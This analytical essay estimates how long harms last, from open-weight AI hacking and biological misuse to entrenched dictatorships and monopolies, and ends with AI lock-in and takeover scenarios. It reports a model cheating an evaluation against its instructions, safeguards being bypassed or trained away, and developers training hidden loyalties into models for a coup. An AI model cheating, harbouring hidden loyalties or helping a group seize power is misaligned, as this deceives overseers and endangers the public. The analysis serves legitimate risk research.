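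Software flaws are roughly that kind of threat. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders in April 2026, they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). But finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody writes a fix and users install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested the period between those last two steps by giving GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes were repairing and produced working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers until users install it, so D has to include that wait.

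### Relative and absolute danger

A model's relative danger depends on how it compares with the tools defenders have. Its absolute danger is the harm a person can do with it, however good other models are. The gap between open models and the frontier measures only relative danger, and it can hold steady while open models become much more dangerous in absolute terms.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July. But open models had improved so much that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Five months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations, anyone could download a comparable model.

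The lag between open and closed models may not matter to a particular attacker. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind on the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can manage tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. For tasks under eight hours, however, Mozilla finds that either kind of model is good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open software and presents this as good news for customers, but it applies equally to a criminal whose task would take a person six hours. The better closed model gives him no advantage, and he can still use this year's open models after better ones come out next year.

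Hacking targets change, so a model's danger should depend heavily on how it compares with current defences. An old model that is good at exploiting last year's flaws fails against a system whose owner has repaired them. For the same reason, an old open model is a weaker check on whoever holds the newest one. But many owners never make the repairs. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, observed in September that opportunistic criminals were still doing well with years-old flaws and had little reason to look for new ones. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that a model well short of the frontier could transform cybercrime, because it can help with many stages of an attack and nobody is watching when it runs on the criminal's own machines. If they are right, a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous for several years.

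Running an older open model is also cheap. In AISI's tests, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress, but an attacker may accept that because they could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### How released weights can become more dangerous

Anyone with a released model's weights can go on training them, using methods that nobody knew about when the developer tested the model. The argument from obsolescence depends on the model staying fixed while the world around it improves, and it need not stay fixed.

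A safety test on release day gives a lower limit on what people will eventually be able to do with a model's weights. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues took an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published the previous September and trained it on only 1,000 questions with worked-out reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 specialised chips. They also used a simple technique to make the model think longer before answering. The model went from solving 8 of the 30 problems in a difficult school mathematics competition to solving 17. Alibaba could hardly have measured this ability before release, because the training recipe did not yet exist.

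GLM-5.3 shows how quickly further training can add hacking skills. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes the model as the product of new post-training, meaning further training of an existing base, and it came out only two months after GLM-5.2. The base was presumably GLM-5.2's, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the new model's size as 320 billion parameters, less than half that of GLM-5.2, so Z.ai may have started from something else. If it did use the older base, much of the danger of GLM-5.3 was already within reach of anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June and could pay for the training.

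Most people who download a model could not have done this training themselves, because it takes expertise and a lot of computing power. But only one group has to succeed and publish the result. Defenders may also have to catch up more than once, since each improved version may find flaws that the last one missed.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 and the autumn attacks

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay. About a month later, on 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of the model. They found that it could build complete attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview had done in April. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious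 people could do, though they accept that defenders can use the model too.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so its conclusion deserves some suspicion. The finding about capability has independent support, because CAISI had already published its own assessment and Epoch AI's index ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models. The comparison of safeguards is less informative than it looks, because a serious attacker can train the refusals away instead of using tricks that work 64% of the time. Such an attacker's success rate is close to 100%, and would have been even if Z.ai had trained the model to refuse more firmly.

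Test scores also may not translate directly into successful attacks. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but in a separate evaluation the model broke its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). And noze points out that in the paper behind one popular cyber benchmark, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws, and a criminal would have to do the same checking.

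The sharpest criticism came from Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models. In early October he argued that the people raising the alarm had made a testable prediction and that it was failing, since GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little sign of unusual harm. He thought that even if Mythos had leaked in April, attacks would have risen faster but not suddenly changed in kind.

Within weeks, a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October" affected the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, among others. Hackers were also suspected of stealing billions in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Lambert (2026) revisits his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by it but is nervous about it, and he concedes that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone not already expecting a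 rough period. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A rise in disclosures is ambiguous in any case, because defenders report flaws to get them fixed.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had a better view of actual attacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) covers the centre's 24 November report of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

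That is partly encouraging, because nobody has to invent a new defence. But the advice is old, and the victims had not followed it. The recovery rate for this kind of harm therefore depends mainly on how fast ordinary organisations adopt existing protections, and Sanabria's observation about old flaws suggests that many take years. The report also does not measure how much open weights contributed, since some of the attackers were using other people's access to hosted models. It does count against the extreme predictions on both sides, because autumn 2026 was plainly worse than Lambert expected in early October, but public infrastructure did not collapse.

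### Whether biology favours attackers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that biology may be a much harder case. He was replying to an open letter in which technology companies supported open weights and asserted that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. He does not want to ban open models as a category and thinks developers should settle the question by testing models before release.

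Software defenses can spread faster than medical ones. A company can send a fix to a hundred million computers overnight, but manufacturers have to make every dose of a vaccine and somebody has to inject it. Software attacks also go out of date, since last year's attack on a browser fails once people update the browser. Because the human body does not change from year to year, instructions that would help someone cause an outbreak in 2026 could still help in 2036, even if the model that wrote them seems primitive by then.

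The safety organisation SaferAI found that the open model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological and cyber tasks, and that it refused none of the tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

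The best reply to Amodei is that would-be attackers lack practical laboratory skill rather than advice, and people learn that skill slowly and with many failures. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the organisation Active Site had 153 beginners try a series of laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses, some with AI models and some with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core series, against 6.6% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. This is good evidence about beginners using the models of mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about people with some training using the models of late 2026.

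Defenders can also prepare without knowing which disease is coming. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, and governments can stockpile good masks and improve building ventilation. Even Warp Speed partly supports this reply. Moderna settled its vaccine design within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, then spent most of the next eleven months on trials and manufacturing. Governments could do some of that work in advance.

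This reply seems to me more convincing about the chance of an attack than about how long the danger lasts. If practical skill is the obstacle, the yearly probability of a catastrophe, c, is lower than Amodei fears. But the recovery rate, h, would rise only once countries had built those defences, which would take years of spending that most have barely begun.

### Estimating a recovery rate for each harm

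A single recovery rate for "misuse" would average harms that end in months with harms that may last for decades. The estimates above suggest a way to treat each harm separately.

1. Choose one harm and the people likely to cause it, for example extortion of hospitals by criminal gangs. Record what they can already do without the model.
2. Estimate how long they would wait for a substitute if the developer withheld the model. Use the frontier gap for that particular skill, or the time until the next comparable open model if the developer is not at the frontier. Divide one by the wait in years to get the substitution rate, s. A six-month wait gives s = 2.
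3. Estimate how long it will take to protect half of the targets, counting from release and ending when the protection is in place. If that takes T years, the defence rate is d = 0.69/T, because a constant rate halves what remains in that time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the model as it might be after a year of other people's training. If the improved version would defeat the new defences, use a longer T.
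5. Add the rates. The harm that this release adds ends when either a substitute or a defence arrives, so h = s + d. For the total danger from having such a capability in circulation, use d alone.
6. Estimate the probability p that defence never succeeds, and put it into the formula for a harm that may be permanent.

The table applies the first five steps to three harms, with a six-month wait for a substitute in each case. The times for defence are my guesses and only illustrate the method.

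| Harm | Half the targets protected after | Average duration of the harm one release adds | Average duration of the danger itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on flaws that already have fixes | 6 months | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| Attacks on equipment that owners rarely update | 5 years | 5.6 months | 7 years |
| Help with biological weapons | 10 years | 5.8 months | 14 years |

The third column hardly varies, while the fourth ranges from nine months to fourteen years. A developer who says a model's release will matter for only half a year and a critic who says its danger will last for a decade may both be right.

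The low figures in the third column also depend on other developers continuing to publish. If every developer reasons that a rival will release something similar within six months, each can regard its own contribution as small even though the danger lasts for fourteen years. A government setting a rule for all developers should therefore use the fourth column. So should a single developer if the others have agreed not to publish models with a certain biological capability, because the substitution rate is then close to zero and the first release to break the agreement adds about fourteen years of danger.

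## How often entrenched rulers and monopolies have been removed

No ruler or company has yet entrenched itself through AI and then lost power, so any estimate of how often entrenched control ends has to come from older cases. Political scientists have recorded when nearly every dictatorship since the Second World War began and ended. The record for companies covers only a few famous monopolies. Both records suggest that concentrated power usually ends, though it tends to take decades.

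### How long autocratic regimes last

The most useful count, from Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *New Data Set* (2014), covers 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some time between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and who can influence them, so a regime can outlast its leader. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, who belonged to the same ruling circle, took over and the regime continued. But when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran and his advisers in 1979, one autocratic regime ended and another began.

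The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years. Leaders lasted about seven years on average, and the regime survived the leader's fall about half the time. An unbroken spell of autocracy, which can contain several regimes in a row, had a median length of 23 years in one data set and 28 in another. Which figure is relevant depends on what counts as recovery. The 14-year median applies if recovery means removing a particular ruling clique, and the longer medians apply if it means that voters can dismiss their government.

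Some kinds of regime are much more fragile than others. In a military regime, a group of officers governs and can restrain the leader. In a personalist regime, one man, who may or may not be an officer, controls policy and appointments. Military and personalist regimes together had a median length of only 8 years. Monarchies and dominant-party regimes, in which a ruling party controls policy and the choice of leaders, lasted about as long as the spells of autocracy. In an average year, about 13% of military regimes fell, but only about 2% of monarchies did.

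| Type of regime | Typical length | Ended by force | Democracy followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8 years | 43% | 62% |
| Personalist | 8 years | over 90% | 36% |
| Dominant-party | about 23 years | 64% | under 45% |

The last two columns come from *Military Rule*, a companion article by Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014). Force here includes coups, uprisings, insurgencies and foreign invasions. Officers can often negotiate a return to barracks and keep their careers, whereas 69% of personalist leaders were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing power. Personalist rulers therefore have good reason to fight rather than step down.

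How a regime ends strongly predicts what comes next. Fewer than one in five forced removals led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of removals through elections or rule changes by insiders. Geddes and colleagues caution that they did not control for other differences between the countries, so it does not follow that a negotiated exit would have produced democracy in Libya. After the Cold War, the chance that a regime's end would lead to democracy rose to about two in three for dominant-party regimes and one in two for personalist ones.

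Regimes look shorter-lived when smaller changes count as the start of a new regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes since 1789. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, but Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953. For the countries and years in both data sets, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods.

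### Whether dictatorships have become more durable

Democracy Digest cites an estimate by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since. They attribute much of the increase to digital surveillance and censorship. If so, the post-war average would underestimate how long dictatorships last now.

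But a count from the same researchers points to a smaller change. In *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, Frantz and Wright count 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Geddes and colleagues count 54 dictatorships in power in 2010, near the middle of that period. With roughly 54 regimes in power, 44 falls in 18 years is about 4.5% a year, not much below the rate since 1946. One possible explanation is that fewer new dictatorships appeared after the Cold War, so the remaining ones were older on average even though each was about as likely to fall as before.

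### Reversing a slide, and the record of mass resistance

Many countries have reversed a democratic decline before a would-be autocrat was entrenched. Researchers at V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that measures democracy worldwide, studied declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. In 46% of them, democracy broke down and then recovered, a pattern they call a U-turn. On average the reversal came within five years of the start of the decline. In the last 30 years, democracy returned after 54% of breakdowns.

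V-Dem reads this as a sign that recovery is becoming more common. But the 54% excludes declines that stopped short of a breakdown. U-turns make up 42% of all recent declines in democracies, slightly less than the 46% for the whole period, though some recent declines may still turn around.

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a turnaround as a decline in democracy closely followed by, and linked to, democratisation. A country that recovers after forty years of dictatorship would not fit this definition. The five-year average is therefore good evidence that early reversals happen quickly, but it doesn't show how long a regime that has already survived five years is likely to last.

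Evidence on popular resistance has become more discouraging. In their 2011 book on civil resistance, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By this standard, 53% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports Chenoweth's later finding that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen below 34% since 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated, but this figure covers a different set of movements, since Chenoweth's campaigns also include struggles for independence.

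In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to governments learning to respond more skilfully and partly to changes in the movements' structure and capabilities. The movements could correct the second cause themselves.

A regime's yearly risk of being removed by a campaign depends on how often campaigns occur as well as how often they succeed. If a regime faces one serious campaign every ten years, a 34% chance of success adds about 3.4 percentage points to its yearly risk of falling, and a 10% chance adds one point. Protest is also only one of several ways that regimes fall. Of the 44 regimes that Frantz and Wright counted, protests removed ten and elections removed nineteen.

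### Four American monopolies and Google

By about 1880, Standard Oil controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining. Ohio's supreme court ordered the Standard Oil trust to dissolve in 1892, but the owners reorganised under New Jersey's more permissive laws. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34 parts. By then its share of refining had fallen to about two-thirds, because prospectors had found huge oil fields in Texas and elsewhere, where new companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew up. John D. Rockefeller received shares in every part and became richer after the break-up than before.

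AT&T lasted much longer because the government accepted its monopoly. In 1913 the company agreed to let independent telephone companies use its long-distance lines, and regulators mostly left its dominance alone for the next half-century. The Justice Department sued in 1949, but the case ended in 1956 with the company intact. Microwave radio then let companies carry long-distance calls without laying cables across the country, and from the late 1960s regulators allowed rivals such as MCI to sell this service. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. In 2005 one of those companies, by then called SBC, bought AT&T and took its name.

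The courts achieved the least against IBM. The government sued in January 1969, when IBM sold around 70% of the country's computers, and dropped the case in 1982. By then, smaller and cheaper machines were creating a market that IBM could not control. IBM's own personal computer, launched in 1981, used a Microsoft operating system and an Intel processor, so other manufacturers could copy it. IBM made its first annual loss in 1991. The lawsuit may still have helped, because the threat of it was one reason IBM began selling software separately from its machines in 1969. This gave independent software companies a market.

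Microsoft inherited much of IBM's power. The Justice Department sued in 1998 over the company's campaign against the web browser Netscape, and a judge ordered a break-up in 2000. An appeals court overturned that order a year later but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. The final settlement only imposed rules on the company's conduct, and Windows remained on more than 90% of personal computers for years. Microsoft failed in smartphones, which began to outsell personal computers at the end of 2010. It largely kept its desktop monopoly, but software on other devices had become important too.

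| Company | Approximate period of dominance | Years | Main federal lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1880–1911 | 31 | Break-up after 5 years |
| AT&T | 1913–1984 | 71 | Break-up after 9 years |
| IBM | 1956–1991 | 35 | Dropped after 13 years |
| Microsoft | 1990–2010 | 20 | Settlement after 4 years |

The dates are debatable, especially for IBM and Microsoft, which declined gradually.

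Google, like Microsoft and unlike Standard Oil, has so far avoided a breakup. The Justice Department sued in October 2020 over the company's search engine, which handled about 90% of American searches. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. But in September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement. He prohibited exclusive contracts, including for Google's AI assistant Gemini, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. New competition from AI chatbots influenced his decision. In December he limited default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government filed its own appeal in February. After more than five years of litigation, Google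 faced new rules but still dominated search.

### Converting durations into yearly rates

The median regime can be put on the same scale as the harm from a released model in four steps.

1. Half of the regimes ended within 14 years, so at a constant recovery rate h, e^(−14h) = 0.5.
2. Solving this gives h = 0.693/14 = 0.0495, or about 5% a year, and an average duration of about 20 years. The average is longer than the median because a few regimes last a very long time.
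3. A second calculation checks the result. With 54 of the 280 regimes still in power in 2010, 226 had ended. Dividing by the data set's 4,587 yearly observations gives 226/4,587 = 0.0493, almost exactly the same.
4. If only a return to democracy counts as recovery, the rate has to be lower. Fewer than half of the endings led to democracy, so h is below 0.025 and the average duration is over 40 years. The 28-year median for spells of autocracy leads to a similar figure, 0.693/28 = 0.025.

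The illustrative rate of 0.02 for an entrenched ruler is therefore somewhat pessimistic for an ordinary dictatorship and about right for a monarchy. The choice between recovery rates of 0.05 and 0.025 also matters. If an entrenched government has a 1% chance each year of causing an irreparable catastrophe, the total probability of catastrophe is 17% at the higher rate and 29% at the lower one.

For a single monopoly, the simplest estimate of the yearly rate of ending, h, is one divided by the number of years it took to end. Standard Oil's monopoly took 31 years, so h = 1/31 = 0.032, or about 3% a year. But one case is very weak evidence. If the true rate is constant, the 95% confidence interval for the average duration runs from about 8 years to more than 1,200.

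Pooling the four companies gives four endings in 157 years, or h = 0.025, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 5.6% a year. This is close to the rate of return to democracy, but probably by coincidence. Google has dominated search since about 2005, and adding its 21 years without an ending lowers the estimate to 4/178 = 0.022. The sample is also biased toward famous companies, and all four are American. De Beers, which operated largely beyond the reach of American courts, dominated the diamond trade for most of the twentieth century.

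### What a recovery rate leaves out

A regime that is removed quickly can still be among the worst. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years, from April 1975 until the Vietnamese army drove them out in January 1979. That duration alone would give a recovery rate of about 27% a year, far better than the median regime's. But between 1.5 and 2 million people died in those years, roughly a fifth or more of the population. The comparison has to count those deaths in the yearly harm, L.

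An average of completed durations would leave out regimes that have not ended yet, including the longest-lived, so step 3 includes the years of all 280. At most 54 of the 280 regimes, or 19%, could have been permanent, and several of those have since fallen. A 65-year record is too short to distinguish a regime that will last for 150 years from one that will last forever. Djuve and colleagues begin with the remark that "All political regimes eventually die", but this has been shown only for regimes that have already ended. Fortune (2026) cites V-Dem's latest report, which counts 92 autocracies and finds that democracy has fallen to a level not seen since 1978.

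A constant rate is also wrong for a regime that has already lasted a long time. Djuve and colleagues note that regimes are most fragile when they are young. Some of this is selection, because the fragile regimes tend to fall first. Suppose half of all regimes fall at 13% a year, like military regimes, and the other half at 2%, like monarchies. The average rate starts at 7.5%. After twenty years, nine-tenths of the surviving regimes are the durable kind, and the average rate has dropped to 3.1%, even though no single regime has become harder to remove. The lower figure is therefore the better starting point for judging a ruler already twenty years in power.

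Removing a ruler does not always lead to lasting democracy. Egypt removed Mubarak in 2011 and elected a president in 2012, but the army overthrew him a year later. Tunisia was the one clear democratic success when Geddes and colleagues wrote about the Arab uprisings, but in 2021 its president suspended parliament and began ruling by decree. They also described the Syrian regime as "falling as we write", but it did not fall until December 2024, a decade after their article appeared and after a civil war that had killed hundreds of thousands of people.

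Monopolies have successors too. Microsoft took over much of the power that IBM lost, and Google and Apple took over much of Microsoft's. Customers still benefited in some ways, because each new monopolist controlled a different product and had to persuade people to use it.

### What brought rulers and monopolists down

Every dictator eventually dies, but the death seldom ends the regime. The natural death of a leader was the rarest type of regime ending that Djuve and colleagues recorded. Spain is an exception. After Francisco Franco died in November 1975, the king he had chosen as his successor supported reform, and the country held free elections in June 1977. More often, the dictator's inner circle agrees on a replacement. A death or an approaching succession endangers a regime mainly when that circle cannot agree.

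Splits among insiders are much more common. In Djuve and colleagues' data, regimes ended most often through coups, followed by changes directed by the rulers themselves. Military regimes are especially vulnerable because many officers care more about keeping the army united than about staying in government. Dictators can reduce the risk by building a civilian party as a counterweight to the army. Regimes whose military founders built one lasted about three times as long on average as those without one.

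Whether a popular uprising succeeds often depends on whether soldiers will shoot at protesters. In 2000 the Serbian army refused to shoot at crowds protesting against Slobodan Milošević's fraudulent election, and its refusal helped bring him down. The Egyptian army arguably abandoned Mubarak when it faced the same choice. Geddes and colleagues note that dictators usually assign repression to special security services because they do not trust ordinary soldiers to fire on fellow citizens. A ruler who could use machines instead of soldiers would have less reason to fear such a refusal.

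Economic failure makes both coups and uprisings more likely. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes were more likely to break down when growth was slow or negative, and that poor countries were particularly prone to uprisings. A crisis leaves a government with less money to pay its supporters. It can also help opponents coordinate, because everyone notices it at once. The link between economic failure and regime breakdown was much weaker when the rulers directed the change themselves.

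Defeat in war has ended some of the most brutal regimes, including those in Germany and Japan in 1945. It can also end a regime indirectly by discrediting it at home, as happened to Argentina's junta after it lost the Falklands War to Britain in June 1982. The country elected a civilian president in October 1983. Losing a foreign patron can have a similar effect. The number of dominant-party dictatorships fell by about half at the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union stopped supporting its allies and then collapsed.

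This also helps explain why regimes tend to fall in clusters. According to Djuve and colleagues, about 20% of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, compared with 1% to 5% a year from 1880 to the First World War. Regimes with the same weaknesses or patron can fall together, but in quiet periods nearly all survive. The post-war average of 5% a year includes the collapse of European empires and of the Soviet bloc, neither of which can happen again.

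The most important reason the four companies lost their monopolies was a new technology or source of supply that they did not own. Texan oil fields, microwave links, personal computers and smartphones each gave rivals a way around a monopoly. Courts and regulators helped most when such a way already existed, as when they let MCI compete with AT&T. A monopolist that could buy or copy every promising alternative, or deny it the supplies it needed, would be much harder to displace than any of the four.

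## How advanced AI could make control permanent

Several writers argue that advanced AI could protect a ruler or a company from the dangers that brought down earlier ones, such as disobedient soldiers, plots and rival inventions. Control might never end if AI removed all of these dangers, but removing only some would just delay its end, so each danger needs to be examined separately.

### What AI would do to each cause of removal

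A ruler whose armed drones and police robots obey orders doesn't have to wonder whether conscripts will fire on a crowd. A general strike loses its force if machines can run the ports and power stations. An economic crisis is also less dangerous to a ruler who needs fewer supporters, because there are fewer people to pay. All this requires very large numbers of machines that can do physical work as well as office work.

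Coups have ended more regimes than uprisings have, and plotters have to communicate, which gives surveillance a chance to catch them. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants for 16 million people, but could not read everything they collected. With AI, surveillance is no longer limited by the number of people available to do the reading. But whoever runs the surveillance is in the best position to plot. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency assassinated President Park Chung-hee. A ruler could avoid this danger by giving the job to an AI system, but would then depend on that system.

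Death and succession would threaten a ruler's control less if an AI system could go on pursuing the ruler's aims or medicine could keep the ruler alive. Foreign enemies would be less of a threat to a state with a large technological lead. A company whose AI makes most new inventions would be harder to surprise with a new technology than IBM was.

If the causes act independently, the recovery rate is the sum of the rates for each one, so control is permanent only if every cause is disabled. Frantz and Wright's count for 2000 to 2017 implies a total rate of about 4.5% a year, with protests and elections accounting for 29 of the 44 falls. Suppose AI let every ruler always defeat protests and rig elections, but changed nothing else. The rate would fall to 4.5% × 15/44, or about 1.5% a year, and the average duration would rise from 22 years to 65. That would be terrible for the people living under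 these regimes, but far from permanent. Even if AI cut the total rate to 0.5% a year, control would last 200 years on average.

### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how such control might begin in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Their first premise is that AI will be able to do the work for which coup-makers have always needed other people, such as planning, hacking, fighting and running ministries. Their second is that a few people could get this AI to obey them alone, which might happen in three ways:

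- A head of state could openly order that military or government AI be loyal to him personally.
- A developer could train a hidden loyalty into models that the government later buys, and those models could pass it on to the systems they help to build.
- The leaders of a company or state project could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves while everyone else uses weaker models.

The third premise is that courts, rival officials and the rest of the army would notice too late or be too weak to respond.

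The weakest premise is that the AI would obey. A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a coup-maker has to trust AI systems to seize power, and can't easily use humans to control them at the same time. The systems could then keep the power for themselves. The argument also doesn't explain how a group would stay in power after taking over, and many successful coup-makers have lost it within a few years.

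### Why totalitarian rule might stop softening

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about how such a group might stay in power in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. A totalitarian regime tries to control all of society, including what people believe. In highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan says the best thing about such regimes is that the main ones did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao. The successors believed in the system less than the founders had, and Caplan also thought that richer, freer countries abroad undermined the rulers' faith in it.

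In his account, therefore, totalitarianism can be stable only if technology solves the problem of succession and no free countries remain. Longer lives for leaders or better screening of their successors might solve the succession problem, and a world government might eliminate free countries. In an extract on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, but admitted that this was guesswork. He also warned that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes might cause this one.

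A totalitarian world government is the weakest part of Caplan's scenario, since the world has nearly 200 states and some have nuclear weapons. But North Korea's history suggests that totalitarianism may be able to last without one. Its regime has lasted since 1948, passed power from father to son twice, and remained totalitarian beside a far richer and freer neighbour. This counts against Caplan's explanation of why such regimes soften, but makes his fear of lasting totalitarianism more plausible.

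### How AI could preserve a ruler's aims

"AGI and Lock-in" (2022), a more technical paper by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of aims, and an institution that competently pursues them, for millions of years or longer. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can.

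In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill retells the steps. A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. It then gives the AGI authority over all military and police machines, and stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. If the working systems drift from their original goals as they learn, an original copy can be reloaded to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution, instead of letting the Supreme Court interpret it.

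The argument depends on three premises: AGI is possible, its makers can give it the aims they intend, and it has enough power behind it to defeat any attack. "AGI and Lock-in" is mainly about whether an institution based on such an AGI is feasible, and says much less about whether anyone will build one.

Its second premise seems the least secure. Exact copying preserves the weights, but a system made in 2040 would have to judge disputes in 2540 that its makers never imagined. It would need other systems to explain the world, and these could mislead it. The makers would also have to get the aims right at the start, because the arrangement is designed to prevent later correction.

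### How temporary control could renew itself

MacAskill considers a wider class of outcomes, which he calls persistent path-dependence. An outcome qualifies if history could easily have gone another way, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and those effects predictably change how good the future is expected to be. Rule by a dictator who could give up power but never chooses to would count.

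MacAskill describes several ways control could become permanent besides AGI-run institutions. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, every member of the Politburo and the police could have been Stalin. Rulers might design subjects who approve of them, and would then not need surveillance. Powerful people might alter their own minds so that they could never change their beliefs. And once society has discovered nearly everything it can, new inventions will stop disrupting the existing order. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

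His most useful idea for judging how long control lasts is "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then use those to secure another forty, and so on. Whether it can last forever depends on whether its odds improve at each renewal. If each renewal has a 10% chance of failing, the regime has a 48% chance of surviving the first seven periods, which last 1,270 years, but it is certain to fall eventually. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves each time, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever. These figures are illustrative, and nobody could tell the two cases apart during the first decade.

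The weakest premise is that the odds keep improving. Rulers have always used power to gain more of it, and most of their regimes have still ended. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. But a roulette ball settles because friction slows it, and the argument has to establish that something similar is true of history.

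### Three claims about how long control would last

People who say AI could "lock in" a regime may mean very different things, and the strongest claim depends on much more being true than the weakest does.

| Claim | What those in control need | Must outside rivals be absent? |
|---|---|---|
| Control lasts for decades | Forces that obey, enough surveillance to break up plots, and a steady income | No |
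| Control lasts while one technology leads | The same, plus better AI and more computing power than any challenger | No, but they must stay behind |
| Control lasts indefinitely | AI that keeps the same aims through every replacement, and protection against later inventions, accidents and changes of heart | Yes, unless they cannot attack successfully or have bound themselves not to |

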